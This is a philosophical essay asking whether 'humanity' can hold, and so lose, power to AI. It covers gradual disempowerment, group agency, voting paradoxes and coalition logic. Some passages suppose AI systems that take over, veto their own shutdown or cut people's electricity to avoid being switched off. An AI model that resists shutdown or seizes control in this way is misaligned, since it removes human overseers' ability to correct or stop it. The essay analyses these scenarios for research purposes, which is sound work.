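# Whether humanity as a collective can be disempowered

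## What it means to say that AI could disempower humanity

Human disempowerment means that human beings lose the power to shape their own lives and societies. In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the term can include outcomes in which people survive, and even live comfortably, while very capable AI systems make the decisions that people used to make. Researchers argue about how likely this is and how it would happen, but they say less about who would lose power. They usually say "humanity", but humanity has no government and no common will, and some people have vastly more power than others. Whether humanity in this sense can hold power, and therefore lose it, is open to dispute.

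### The claim and its loser

In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, a version of the claim that later writers have widely taken up. In this version, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without a machine seizing power or an abrupt jump in AI capability, and the individual systems may appear to do what their operators intend.

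Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human preferences tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human labour and thought. AI that does the same work more cheaply removes that dependence and also weakens the steering. The loss of human influence in one system then spreads to the others, since a company that has grown rich with few employees can spend its money on changing the law. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes their description of the end state, in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues think that this could be permanent, and that it would then be an existential catastrophe, meaning an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential.

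They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment is a fall in people's share of power as AI systems' share grows. People could become much richer while this happened, just as a family farm can double its income while its share of the national harvest shrinks to almost nothing. Absolute disempowerment means that people can do less than they could before, in the worst case too little to feed and house themselves.

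*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that progress in AI will continue without interruption. This dispute is about whether the loss of power would happen, and resolving it would not settle whose loss it would be.

Kulveit and colleagues are inconsistent about who would be disempowered. They define the end state in terms of "humans", discuss it in terms of "citizens", and refer to "humanity" when they warn that it could be permanent. A footnote mentions what humans want "individually or collectively", but the two can differ. A thousand commuters may each want to drive to work and together want an empty road. The inconsistency matters little in the most extreme scenario. If no human being can influence anything, alone or with others, then citizens, humans and humanity are all without power, whatever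 one takes humanity to be. It matters more in less extreme scenarios, where some people lose power and others don't, or where people keep the power they have separately and lose what they could do together.

The same gap appears in later work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous but have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. It adds that the loss is permanent only if they also have no realistic way to recover that influence. It then represents effective human agency by a single value, with 0 for no meaningful agency and 1 for strong human influence. This is fine as conceptual shorthand, which is all it claims to be, but a single value for some eight billion people assumes an answer about whose agency it measures. If a thousand people direct civilisation and everyone else has no say, the value might be near 1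 or near 0, depending on how one counts.

At the other end of the scale, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and looks for "situational disempowerment", which happens to individual users. It describes the kind that worries Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive. The two may be connected. If people working with AI produce work that departs from human values but still outcompete people working without it, economically important work could drift away from what people value through many small losses by individuals. Even so, a user who relies too heavily on a chatbot loses something different from what a species loses when it no longer directs its civilisation, though "disempowerment" is used for both.

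### Two kinds of power, three ways of losing it

Part of the remedy is to specify which kind of power is meant. Power-to is the capacity to bring about a range of outcomes. Someone with a year's savings can leave a bad job, move to another town or go back to college, and so has more power-to than a colleague with the same wishes and no savings. Power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. A manager who can make a cashier work on Sunday by hinting that he might fire her has power over her, even in weeks when he lets her stay home.

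The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses these notions in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* to distinguish three forms of human disempowerment. He writes about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, but the three forms describe what people would end up without, so they fit a gradual process equally well.

He calls the first of them domination, which means that someone has illegitimate power over another. The word "illegitimate" matters because power over someone can be benign. A good basketball coach decides who trains when and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit, and it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales mostly leaves open what makes such power illegitimate, but suggests that it has to do with whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people subject to it, or without responding to those interests. Domination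 in this sense requires only the ability to exercise such power, but Bales concentrates on cases where AI systems would actually exercise it, because he thinks it fairly clear that sufficiently capable and widespread systems would have the ability.

Incapacitation is a loss of power-to, particularly the capacity to build a flourishing life by getting food and shelter, forming social ties and doing things that seem worth doing. Humans are disenfranchised as a species to the extent that they lack influence over the shape of civilisation. AI systems would then play the key role in deciding how society develops, replacing any process centred on humans, whether democratic or driven by the whim of a single human dictator.

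These can occur separately. An AI system that grew rich and hired people would have power over them, but it might not make their lives worse and could even improve them. A system that took the land and energy people need could incapacitate them without giving anyone an order. Bales also imagines humans who control most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no voice. These people lose little or nothing in their daily lives, but humanity is largely disenfranchised. Bales admits that some would refuse to call this disempowerment. It resembles an extreme case of relative disempowerment, in which humans keep what they had but still become marginal.

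Bales argues that whether AI can gain power without humans losing it depends on the kind of power. Power-over has what he calls a dual nature, meaning that one party's gain is another's loss, though strictly this holds only for domination, as the coach example shows. One party can gain power-to without another losing it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do far more than before, and the patients who recover can do more as well. Bales avoids the term "zero-sum" because it would require a common unit for adding one side's gains to the other side's losses.

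A quick argument for human disempowerment confuses power-to with power-over. People who expect AI systems to seek power usually reason that money, energy and computing help with almost any goal, which is a point about power-to. The argument then adds that one side's gain is the other's loss, which is a claim about power-over, so it doesn't follow that humans must lose. The conclusion may still be true for other reasons. AI systems might acquire resources by depriving people of them, or use their wealth to gain power over people. But these possibilities depend on further premises, and Bales considers the arguments for the strongest of those premises, such as the claim that AI systems will have goals of enormous scope, speculative. Humans could also lose power without AI systems gaining it. Chin and colleagues point out that AI-generated fake evidence could overwhelm the courts and leave people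 with less control over them, without any AI system gaining that control.

In cases of domination and incapacitation, it is fairly clear who loses. Individual people can have masters, and they can lack food, friends and worthwhile work. If that happens to everyone, one can say so without mentioning humanity. Disenfranchisement is harder because Bales defines it for humans as a species, and very few people have ever had much influence over civilisation by themselves. In a footnote, he relates it to a loss of power-with, the ability to act with others for shared ends, and adds that one might also analyse it as a loss of power-to and power-over at the level of society. Both analyses require an account of how a very large number of people can have power together.

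### The no-subject argument

One objection is that talk of humanity losing power is confused, because billions of people cannot hold power collectively. The engineer Edward A. Lee comes close to this view in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021). He asks whom "we" refers to in the question of whether we are losing control to technology. If it refers to all of humanity, which he puts at 7.8 billion people, he finds it absurd to think that so many people could collectively control anything. He concludes that we never had control and so cannot lose it.

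Made explicit, and put in terms of power, the thought becomes what may be called the no-subject argument:

1. To be disempowered is to lose power that one had.
2. Only agents have power.
3. Humanity is not an agent.

Therefore humanity cannot be disempowered.

An agent here is something that forms judgments, decides and acts. Each premise has some appeal. Nobody can vote a man out of an office he never held, and in the same way a loss of power seems to require earlier possession. As for the claim that only agents have power, a flood changes a great deal, but it undertakes nothing, and the sort of power that matters in politics seems to belong to those who can do things on purpose. The denial that humanity is an agent rests on plain facts about how people are organised. Chin and colleagues, who are no friends of the conclusion, grant most of those facts: at the scale of humanity they find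 no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. (A control loop, in their sense, is a repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.)

Lee also relies on a claim that the numbered argument leaves out. He thinks that technology evolves, with engineers supplying mutations and the surrounding culture helping to determine which of them spread, so that nobody designs the result from the top down. If he is right, even a small, perfectly organised group would have much less control than it believed, so humanity's lack of organisation is only part of the difficulty. He allows, though, that people can nudge the process, as gentle nudging can turn a supertanker. This is a considerable concession, because the ability to nudge is a modest form of power-to that people can lose.

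The argument's conclusion that humanity cannot be disempowered also holds only as long as humanity is not an agent. Given the other premises, humanity has no power to lose today because it is not an agent today. But if people one day set up institutions that made humanity an agent, it could acquire power and later lose it.

The requirement that humanity must first have had the power it loses can also be disputed. Bales introduces disenfranchisement as humanity losing the influence it "would otherwise have". This compares the world after AI takeover with the world as it would have gone without one, rather than with the world before. By this standard, if somebody diverts an inheritance, the heir has lost something without ever having had it. "Disempowerment" usually means something stricter, a loss of power by someone or something that had it, and this sense gives the no-subject argument its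 best chance. Anyone who prefers the comparison with what would otherwise have happened can reject the first premise, but will still need to say whose influence it would have been.

### Three readings of "humanity"

On the aggregative reading, humanity's power is some function of the power of individual people, such as the sum, the median or a weighted index. This reading can accept all three premises. Persons are agents, the power is theirs, and "humanity" is a convenient word for them. Its defender denies that the conclusion undermines the warning, because the warning was about nearly everyone losing power, which can happen even if there is no separate entity called humanity to lose it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) notes that Lewis, arguing against collective moral responsibility shortly after the Second World War, took talk of collective agency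 to be at most shorthand for an aggregation of individual acts. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) similarly defines the "will of humanity" in terms of all people's deliberate preference judgments about possible futures, though it acknowledges that its case for relying on this will seems to treat it as a monolith.

The joint-ability reading identifies humanity's power with what people could bring about together. It accepts that humanity is not an agent but denies that only agents have power. Stephanie Collins defends the view of abilities this requires in *Abilities and Obligations* (2023). She argues that a group of agents can have an ability without itself being an agent, though she denies that groups as large and loose as humanity, or all carbon emitters, can have obligations. Chin and colleagues use the recovery of the ozone layer as their example of a working control loop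 at the scale of humanity, and it fits this reading. People detected the thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and made the ban effective, and it is not obvious that they had to become one agent to do so.

Finally, on the group-agent reading, humanity's power is the power of a single agent that forms judgments, decides and acts. The model is the corporation, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* describes as an agent over and above its members. This reading accepts that only agents have power, so anyone who adopts it and warns that humanity could be disempowered must hold that humanity is an agent. A sceptic can adopt the same reading, deny that humanity is an agent, and reach the no-subject conclusion.

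The argument is therefore strongest against people who use "humanity" as the name of one big agent, which Kulveit and colleagues probably don't. Their description of the disempowered fits the other two readings more naturally. Individual people command resources, to very different degrees, but they can often influence outcomes only in numbers. Voters together decide a national election, for example, though a single vote hardly ever does.

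## Whether humanity is an agent

The third premise of the no-subject argument would be easy to defend if no group could be an agent. The encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* (Shussett 2024) reports that Seumas Miller reserves "intention" for what a person believes he can bring about by acting alone, so groups can't have intentions. But if only agents have power and no group is an agent, then no company has ever had power to lose, and a state loses none when a foreign army occupies it. A defender of the argument who finds this hard to accept has to allow that some groups are agents, and should be able to say what those groups have that humanity lacks.

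Size alone can't explain the difference. Lee's objection rests partly on humanity's size, but India has well over a billion people and still passes laws and signs treaties. According to Shussett, it is often harder for large groups to qualify as agents, but a group's structure and how its members interact matter more than how many there are.

### What a group needs to be an agent

The usual starting point is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They judge whether something is an agent by how it behaves, whatever it is made of. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on those goals in light of its representations. One of their examples is a simple robot whose goal is to keep the bottles and glasses on a table upright. It uses sensors to detect which ones have fallen, and wheels and grippers to reach them and stand them up. An agent's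 representations and goals must also be consistent enough over time to guide what it does. If the robot registered the same bottle as both standing and fallen, it would have no basis for deciding whether to lift it.

An agent also has to cope with varied circumstances. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) contrasts the robot with a sunflower, which turns to follow the sun and does little else. He applies the same test to people on a beach who form a human chain to reach a drowning child. They act together and succeed, but they are not a group agent. Nothing in the group's organisation settles what it would have done if the child had been in danger on a crumbling cliff, so one could only guess what such helpful people would have thought of. A company or a church, by contrast, has a sort of plan for making plans.

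Human groups get such a plan by accepting a voice that speaks for the group, either a single leader's or one produced by a procedure such as voting. The goals and beliefs this voice declares become the group's because the members then act on them. Members can take part without liking it. A worker who took her job to avoid starving still counts as taking part, provided she knows that her work contributes to what the company does. A group with such a voice can also make promises and answer for breaking them.

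Carol Rovane sets a stricter condition in *The Bounds of Agency* (1997). She ties being a person to a commitment to achieve overall rational unity within one point of view, and concludes that several human beings could together make up a single person. She explains in *Group Agency and Individualism* (2014) that this commitment involves removing contradictions among one's beliefs, setting priorities among one's values, identifying one's options, and working out which option all of this supports. Rovane allows that agents constantly fall short of this standard. They need only accept it as a standard, so that it makes sense to ask them why they did something and to criticise their answer.

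Rovane's model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The general in charge wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security reasons. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the research, insisted that they meet. He told them not to arrive with conclusions to defend, but to share all their findings and work out together what the findings meant, which none of them could do alone. Rovane offers this as a standard for judging whether a group is an agent, though not as a realistic picture of how very large groups decide. The further a group's actual workings are from this standard, the weaker the grounds for calling it an agent.

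### A company, a state, a crowd and humanity

A company easily passes List and Pettit's test. Its board sets goals, its accounts and market reports track its situation, and its staff act on those goals and that information, even after all its founders have died. It can sign contracts, and courts can hold it to them. On Rovane's test, a company does well to the extent that its managers try to make this year's decisions fit the reasons they gave for last year's. A company whose divisions pursue incompatible strategies and never reconcile them does worse.

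Pettit counts states as group agents too. A government speaks for the state, and when it signs a treaty, the treaty normally binds the next government as well. States meet Rovane's standard less well. If a parliament passes a budget because one party likes the tax cuts and another likes the new hospitals, nobody can say what the state's reason for passing it was. She makes a similar point about her own philosophy department at Columbia, whose members disagreed about nearly every requirement for a doctorate. If they had settled the matter by voting, the colleague who had to explain the rules to students could only have said that a majority had voted for them, for various reasons.

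A crowd leaving a stadium fails both tests. It has no destination beyond those of the people in it. If a gate is locked, people turn back as they notice, and nobody decides where the crowd should go next.

Humanity comes closer to being an agent than the crowd does. Scientists around the world share their findings, and people have sometimes pursued worldwide goals. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, mentions the eradication of smallpox, which no country could have completed alone. But humanity has no voice of the kind Pettit describes. If another civilisation asked humanity to promise to stay out of its solar system, nobody on Earth could make that promise. The UN Secretary-General could reply, but the reply would not commit the governments and companies that own the rockets. Humanity does no better by Rovane's standard, since delegates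 to international talks usually arrive with instructions to defend a position, which Oppenheimer told his scientists not to do.

Nearly everyone wants the species to survive, so one might object that humanity does have a will on basic matters. Rousseau and Rawls, as Rovane reads them, construct the will of a political community in roughly this way. Each citizen reasons alone about the most basic rules for living together, and because all of them reach the same answer, each can stand in for the rest. Rovane regards this as at best a limiting case of group agency, because nobody has to deliberate with anyone else. This approach also fails on more specific questions. People who all want to survive can still disagree about whether to halt a particular technology, and then they need a procedure for reaching one decision from their different opinions.

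### Why opinions don't add up to a will

The obvious procedure is a vote. Suppose the world's people fall into three equal blocs, each with a view on three claims: that AI is dangerous enough to pause, that a pause can be enforced, and that we should pause. Everyone agrees that the third claim is true if and only if the first two are both true.

| | AI is dangerous enough to pause | A pause can be enforced | We should pause |
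|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc's views are consistent. Yet two thirds of humanity think that AI is dangerous enough to justify a pause, two thirds think that a pause can be enforced, and two thirds think that we should not pause. A single agent who held all three views would contradict itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It comes from legal theory, where most judges on a panel may accept each of the grounds for a verdict while a different majority rejects the verdict.

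It arises because the majorities for the two premises consist of different people, and only Bloc 1 belongs to both. If more than three quarters of people accept each premise, then more than half must accept both, so the conclusion will have a majority too. But the threshold rises with the number of premises, reaching nine tenths with five. A real decision to pause AI could easily depend on five, since people also disagree about whether rivals would comply, whether the delay would cost too much, and whether anyone would use the extra time well.

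The dilemma already causes problems for people who cite what humanity wants. With accurate counts, a pollster who asked only about the two premises could report that humanity accepts the case for a pause, while one who asked only about the conclusion could report that humanity opposes a pause.

A cleverer formula than majority rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit, as Shussett reports, identify four conditions that one might want any such formula to meet, and at least one of them has to give. The three blocs show what each concession would mean:

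- The formula should work for any combination of consistent opinions. Giving this up means hoping that people never disagree in the pattern above.
- It should produce a complete and consistent set of views. If humanity adopted only unanimous views, it would avoid contradiction, but it would have no view on any of the three claims.
- It should count everyone equally. Letting Bloc 1 decide alone would give a consistent result and leave two thirds of people without a say.
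- It should treat all claims alike, and settle each one by people's opinions on that claim.

Kenneth Arrow had proved a similar result about preferences in 1951. He considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. A rule that respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options by people's views on that pair alone cannot guarantee a consistent group ranking unless one person's ranking always prevails.

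The usual remedy drops the last condition on the list. People vote only on the premises, and the conclusion follows by logic. Here both premises pass, so humanity pauses. The decision is consistent and comes with reasons anyone could state, but two thirds of people think it is wrong. Bloc 2 also has an incentive to lie. If it votes that AI is not dangerous enough, despite believing the opposite, the first premise fails and Bloc 2 gets the outcome it wants. Whoever decides which claims count as premises also has considerable power.

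Pettit describes a looser version in which members vote on each issue in turn, check whether the latest result contradicts earlier ones, and if so, discuss which vote to give up. Whichever they choose, the group will then hold at least one view that a majority voted against. He concludes that a group agent has to form its own views and cannot simply adopt the majority's opinion on each issue. He adds that if no member will give way, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

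Rovane thinks it is a mistake to start with votes and then repair them. People who vote the same way often do so for different reasons, which will lead them to disagree on the next question. She would have the blocs pool their considerations instead. Bloc 3 would explain why it thinks a pause can be enforced, Bloc 2 would explain its doubts, and everyone would work out what these considerations support when taken together. This is a sensible method for a group the size of an academic department, but it is hard to imagine with eight billion participants.

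None of this rules out humanity becoming an agent one day. It would need a procedure for resolving conflicts among its collective judgments, and people would have to go along with the results, including some that most of them had voted against. Companies and many states manage this to some degree, but humanity as a whole has no such procedure.

### The case for treating humanity as an agent

In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is gaining power but still immature. *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Sandberg 2025) quotes the passage in which Ord looks at humanity "as a group agent, comprising all of us over all time" and considers its virtues and vices. Ord leaves open whether these virtues and vices have fundamental moral significance or are just a useful way of diagnosing weaknesses, so the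 passage doesn't commit him to the view that humanity is literally an agent. In his article from the same year, Ord grants that humanity "is not a coherent agent", but says this is true of all collective agents, and that people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

Ord is right that disagreement by itself doesn't disqualify a group from being an agent, since companies have plenty of it. But a company's directors can settle a disagreement by vote, and the losing side must then accept the result or resign. Humanity has no comparable procedure. Ord's group agent also includes the hundred billion people who lived before us and everyone not yet born. A group can survive changes in its membership, as a church does over centuries, but a church has offices and doctrines that carry its decisions from one generation to the next. Ord's stated purpose is more modest than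 his comparison with companies suggests. He wants to ask what people could accomplish if they acted together, and what responsibilities they share. The first question is about ability, and on Collins's view a group can have abilities without being an agent.

Sandberg goes further and argues that humanity has a character and shows collective agency. He considers the objection that history follows general laws, so that even if each person acts freely, the behaviour of billions is as predictable as the pressure of a gas. He replies that small events sometimes change the whole. The outcome of the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, depended on particular people with different ideas and on a fair amount of chance. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can steer history, but it is better evidence for the agency of the people at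 the conference than for the agency of humanity. Sandberg himself thinks that humanity might become fully autonomous but doubts that it is now, because states have no common authority above them and existing institutions have too little control over what people collectively do.

One of his examples of worldwide coordination is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It may be the best case for saying that humanity can decide something. Almost every state eventually joined, and unlike the rescue on the beach, the agreement was more than a single joint act. The parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers as the science develops, if necessary by a vote that also binds the states that voted against it. They have a goal, a shared picture of the ozone layer's condition, and a way of revising what they do, which is most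 of what List and Pettit require.

However, the thing that meets these conditions is a body of states with one task. If every household in a town joins an association for clearing snow, the association may well be a group agent, but it has no view about the local school. Similarly, one could say that humanity is something like an agent with respect to the ozone layer, though it acts through governments that don't all answer to their people. If so, the third premise is too broad, and humanity could lose at least this power. But the no-subject argument can still use the narrower premise that humanity is not an agent that can decide what happens with AI.

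### The 2026 letter on pacing AI

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*), and soon had more than 1,200. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools are for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the letter does not call for a pause.

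The signatories argue that no single company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all held back. If the comparison is accurate, the companies are not parts of one agent, because a prisoner's dilemma requires at least two agents who choose separately for their own ends. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that he thought pacing was "in everyone's interest". He may well be right, but each company can believe that and still wait for the others to go first. The signatories also had no office to write to that could decide for everyone.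 They wrote to a national government and asked it to support an international effort.

Even so, they were asking for something close to what the rescuers on the beach lacked. Technical tools might let governments check who is training which systems, and governance tools might settle who can order a slowdown and when. A group of states with both would have shared representations and the capacity to act on them in many situations, including ones nobody foresaw when the group formed.

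Such tools could also change the vote among the three blocs. Bloc 2 thinks that AI is dangerous enough to pause, and opposes a pause only because nobody could enforce it. If the tools worked, Bloc 2 would have reason to change its mind about enforcement and therefore about pausing. If it did, two thirds of people would accept the danger and favour pausing, everyone would accept that a pause can be enforced, and the contradiction would disappear. Humanity still would not have made a decision, though. States that had the tools but no agreed rule for using them would be able to observe and act, but would have no shared goal.

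The July letter is therefore best understood as part of the bargaining among several agents, some of whom want to build a body that could act for all of them. It seems premature to call this an agent in formation, since asking for such a body doesn't bind anyone to obey it. It is also unclear whose agent the body would be. Pettit requires little of a group's members, but they must take part knowingly in what the group does. If the United States and a few other countries ran the new body, most people would live with its decisions but take no part in it. A small group of states could meet all of List and Pettit's conditions and control the pace of AI development without making humanity an agent.

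## What people can do together without being one agent

The second premise of the no-subject argument, that only agents have power, can be read in two ways. On the singular reading, anything that has power must itself be an agent. On the plural reading, power always belongs to agents, but several agents can hold it together. The plural reading is enough to explain why a flood has no power in the relevant sense, since a flood contains no agents. But it doesn't support the argument's conclusion, because humanity could consist of agents who hold power together without being an agent itself.

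In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* (2020), the philosopher Bill Wringe gives the example of people who can lift a heavy rock if each of them makes an effort. None of them can lift it alone, so the claim that they can lift it is about what they can do together. Wringe thinks that being able to do something together isn't enough to make people an agent. In May 2017, for example, Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn, who led Britain's two main parties, were perhaps able to make the general election a close contest between them, but nobody would conclude that the two rivals formed an agent.

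### Abilities without an agent

Collins goes further and says that the group itself has the ability. She writes about non-agentive groups, which consist of agents but are not themselves agents. She adopts Rovane's condition for group agency, a commitment to overall rational unity, and discusses only groups that clearly lack this commitment, such as carbon emitters and humanity.

Collins uses "ability" to mean something narrower than a tendency. A vase has a tendency to break when dropped, and a person who knows English has a tendency to understand billboards, since they can't help doing so. Speaking English is an ability because people can usually choose whether to do it. Two people can have an ability together without having anything to do with each other. If Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, they can play a duet, even if they have never met. Collins takes this example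 from the philosopher Barbara Vetter and adds larger ones. A mob without a common plan can storm the US Capitol, buyers and sellers can bring the price of milk to a standard level, and humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable.

Collins supports her examples with three arguments. First, the outcomes depend on relations between what the members do. Jacob and Joe can each play their part in storming the Capitol, but the mob gets in only if many people act in a synchronised way, and neither man can make the others do that. Second, the abilities are multiply realisable, which means that different combinations of individual abilities can underlie the same group ability. If one person can no longer afford to fly and another becomes able to cut down trees, humanity can still ruin the planet. Third, group abilities help to explain events. The ability of all buyers and sellers of milk together explains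 the standard price better than a list of what each was able to do, because the list would leave out how their choices affected one another.

Collins accepts that none of this proves that groups have abilities, but she thinks it supports the claim fairly strongly. A sceptic could accept the relations between people and the explanations that mention them, and still say that the ability belongs to the people together and not to a further thing, the group. Either way, there is a power-to that no single agent holds, so the singular reading of the premise in the no-subject argument is false.

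The sceptic's better objection is that "the mob can storm the Capitol" may only mean that it might happen, as when people say that Krakatoa can erupt or that a pill can cure a headache. Collins replies that we care whether an outcome comes about through agency. Suppose there is a clear path through a forest. The plants may just have grown that way, or thousands of people may have trodden the path over the years without planning to make one. In the second case people made the path, though none of them could have cleared it alone and together they were not an agent. Calling this an ability distinguishes it from what a volcano can do. Not everything that people do together counts as an ability, though. Collins and her mother can't help hearing each other when they are close by, so hearing each other isn't an ability, but making eye contact is, because either of them can close her eyes.

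### What a joint ability requires

On Collins's analysis, a group that isn't an agent can produce an outcome if and only if each member can do their part in a group-wide pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure that outcome. The members needn't know or care about the pattern.

Other philosophers require more. According to Felix Pinkert, exactly one way of producing the outcome must stand out, and each person must believe that she has to do her part in it. Collins objects that there are many ways to storm a building, and that people who buy milk may have no beliefs about how they affect its price. Wringe also argues against the belief condition, using a case in which a few people on a shore start to rescue a drowning crew. At each stage they can see only how to reach the next sailor, and at first none of them believes that they can save everyone. If they do save everyone, and would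 also have done so in slightly different conditions, then it seems that they could do it all along.

Anne Schwenkenbecher's analysis requires that each person can do her part, that the parts are compatible, and that the people could in principle combine them intentionally. Collins answers that some outcomes may come about only if nobody aims at them. A price might settle because everyone is looking for a good deal and nobody is thinking about the market. Similarly, a person can fall asleep, but not intentionally.

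Sean Aas proposes that a group can do something if it would, or probably would, do it if it tried. Collins points out that many people who damage the climate are only trying to go on holiday. She also thinks any analysis of the form "they would if they tried" has a familiar defect. Suppose a hypnotist would paralyse a healthy man's arm the moment the man tried to raise it. Nothing is wrong with the arm yet, so he seems able to raise it, although he would fail if he tried.

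Collins concedes that Aas and Schwenkenbecher may be right about the kind of ability that obligations presuppose, which people must be able to exercise willingly. The same may be true of the kind that matters in warnings about AI, since people worry about losing what they could do on purpose, such as stopping a technology they regret building, and not about losing the ability to ruin the planet by accident.

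Her condition that the pattern must be robust excludes flukes. Fifty philosophers throwing darts at a bull's eye can't produce the outcome in which all fifty hit it, because even if each of them hit it half the time, they would all succeed only about once in a quadrillion rounds. The condition also makes abilities depend on how one describes the outcome. In early 1989 people were probably able to bring down the Berlin Wall, but no group was able to bring it down on 9 November 1989, because no pattern of behaviour would have reliably brought it down that day.

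It is less clear how the condition applies when somebody else would react, because Collins doesn't specify which reactions by outsiders the pattern has to survive. Suppose an AI system does nothing to people now, but would cut off their electricity and communications as soon as they tried to switch it off. If this is like the case of the hypnotist, people are still able to switch it off. If the system's reaction means that the pattern isn't robust, they have lost that ability.

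### What a group can force

Coalition logic, which the logician Marc Pauly developed around 2000, gives a strict definition of what a group can do together. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, treats a situation as a game in which everyone chooses an action at the same time and the choices together determine the outcome. A coalition, which can be any set of players, is effective for a set of outcomes if it can guarantee that the result falls within that set. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, requires the coalition to have a joint strategy *s* such that, for every combination *t* of choices by everyone else, the outcome of *s* and *t* together lies in the set. The same *s* must work against every *t*, so the coalition can't wait to see what the others do before choosing it.

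Suppose that three people look after an AI system, and that it shuts down if and only if at least two of them press a button. None of them can force a shutdown alone, because the other two might not press. Any two of them can force it, and so can all three. They can also keep the system running by not pressing. If the system can veto shutdowns, the three can no longer force one, because the system can refuse whichever buttons they press. They can still keep it running. If the system alone decides whether it shuts down, they can force neither outcome.

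| Who decides | Can the three people force a shutdown? | Can the three people keep the system running? |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three people | Yes | Yes |
| Any two of the three people, but the AI system can veto a shutdown | No | Yes |
| The AI system alone | No | No |

The people lose the power to force a shutdown as soon as the system gets its veto, even if the system would agree to every shutdown they asked for. They had this power only together. No single person could force either outcome before the veto, so what each person can force alone has not changed.

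*Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) names the rows of the table. A coalition that can force an outcome and can also force its opposite has full control, and one that can force neither is in full inability. With the veto in place, the three people are in between, because they can force the system to keep running but not to stop. Wang also shows that if one coalition has full control over something, everyone outside it is in full inability. The converse fails in the game of Matching Pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails. Neither player can force the coins to match or to differ, though together they can force either result. So humanity's inability to settle some question wouldn't show that AI systems can settle it.

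Another of Pauly's results bears directly on the second premise. Suppose that for each thing the players can force together, at least one of them could force it alone. Pauly shows that a single player must then be a dictator, able to force all of these things. So unless there is a dictator, there is always something that people can force only together, and an account of individual power alone leaves it out.

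The joint-ability reading can be made more precise by treating all people and all AI systems whose choices affect the outcome as players. Humanity's power is then the set of outcomes that all people together could force, whatever the AI systems do, and humanity is disempowered when this set shrinks. If people are the only players, together they can bring about any outcome that some combination of their choices would produce, because nobody else can interfere. This is true of Pauly's games partly because chance plays no role in them. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops the assumption that everyone's choices together determine a unique outcome, which is more realistic for a world with storms and epidemics.

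The set of outcomes that people can force together can also gain some outcomes while losing others. For example, AI might give people the means to cure a disease but also acquire a veto over shutdowns, so that people could no longer force one. Neither the old set nor the new one would contain the other, so we would have to judge which outcomes matter more before saying that humanity had lost power overall.

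Pauly also considers decisions that take several steps. In one example, a committee of three drafts one of two versions of a law, and a body of six votes on it, with the chair breaking ties. If the body rejects the draft, the committee must submit another. The chair, one committee member and one member from outside the committee can win every vote in the full body. They can pass a law or reject every draft, but they can't choose which version passes, because they don't have a majority on the committee. People could end up in a similar position if AI systems drafted all the laws and budgets and people only approved or rejected them.

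The difference between what a group can force now and what it can force eventually also matters. If two of the three people can vote to abolish the AI system's veto, they can still shut the system down by doing that first, unless it can also veto the abolition. An AI system that blocks people in one decision does them much less harm than one that controls the rules for all later decisions.

### What larger groups inherit

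A group can do anything that any of its subgroups can do. Collins imagines two journalists, Anna and Berta, who work independently and each know a scandalous fact about the government. If both facts came out, the government would fall. A third journalist, Carol, knows neither fact. Anna, Berta and Carol together can still bring the government down, and Carol's part is to stay out of the way. Humanity can bring it down too, though Collins admits that saying so may be pointless.

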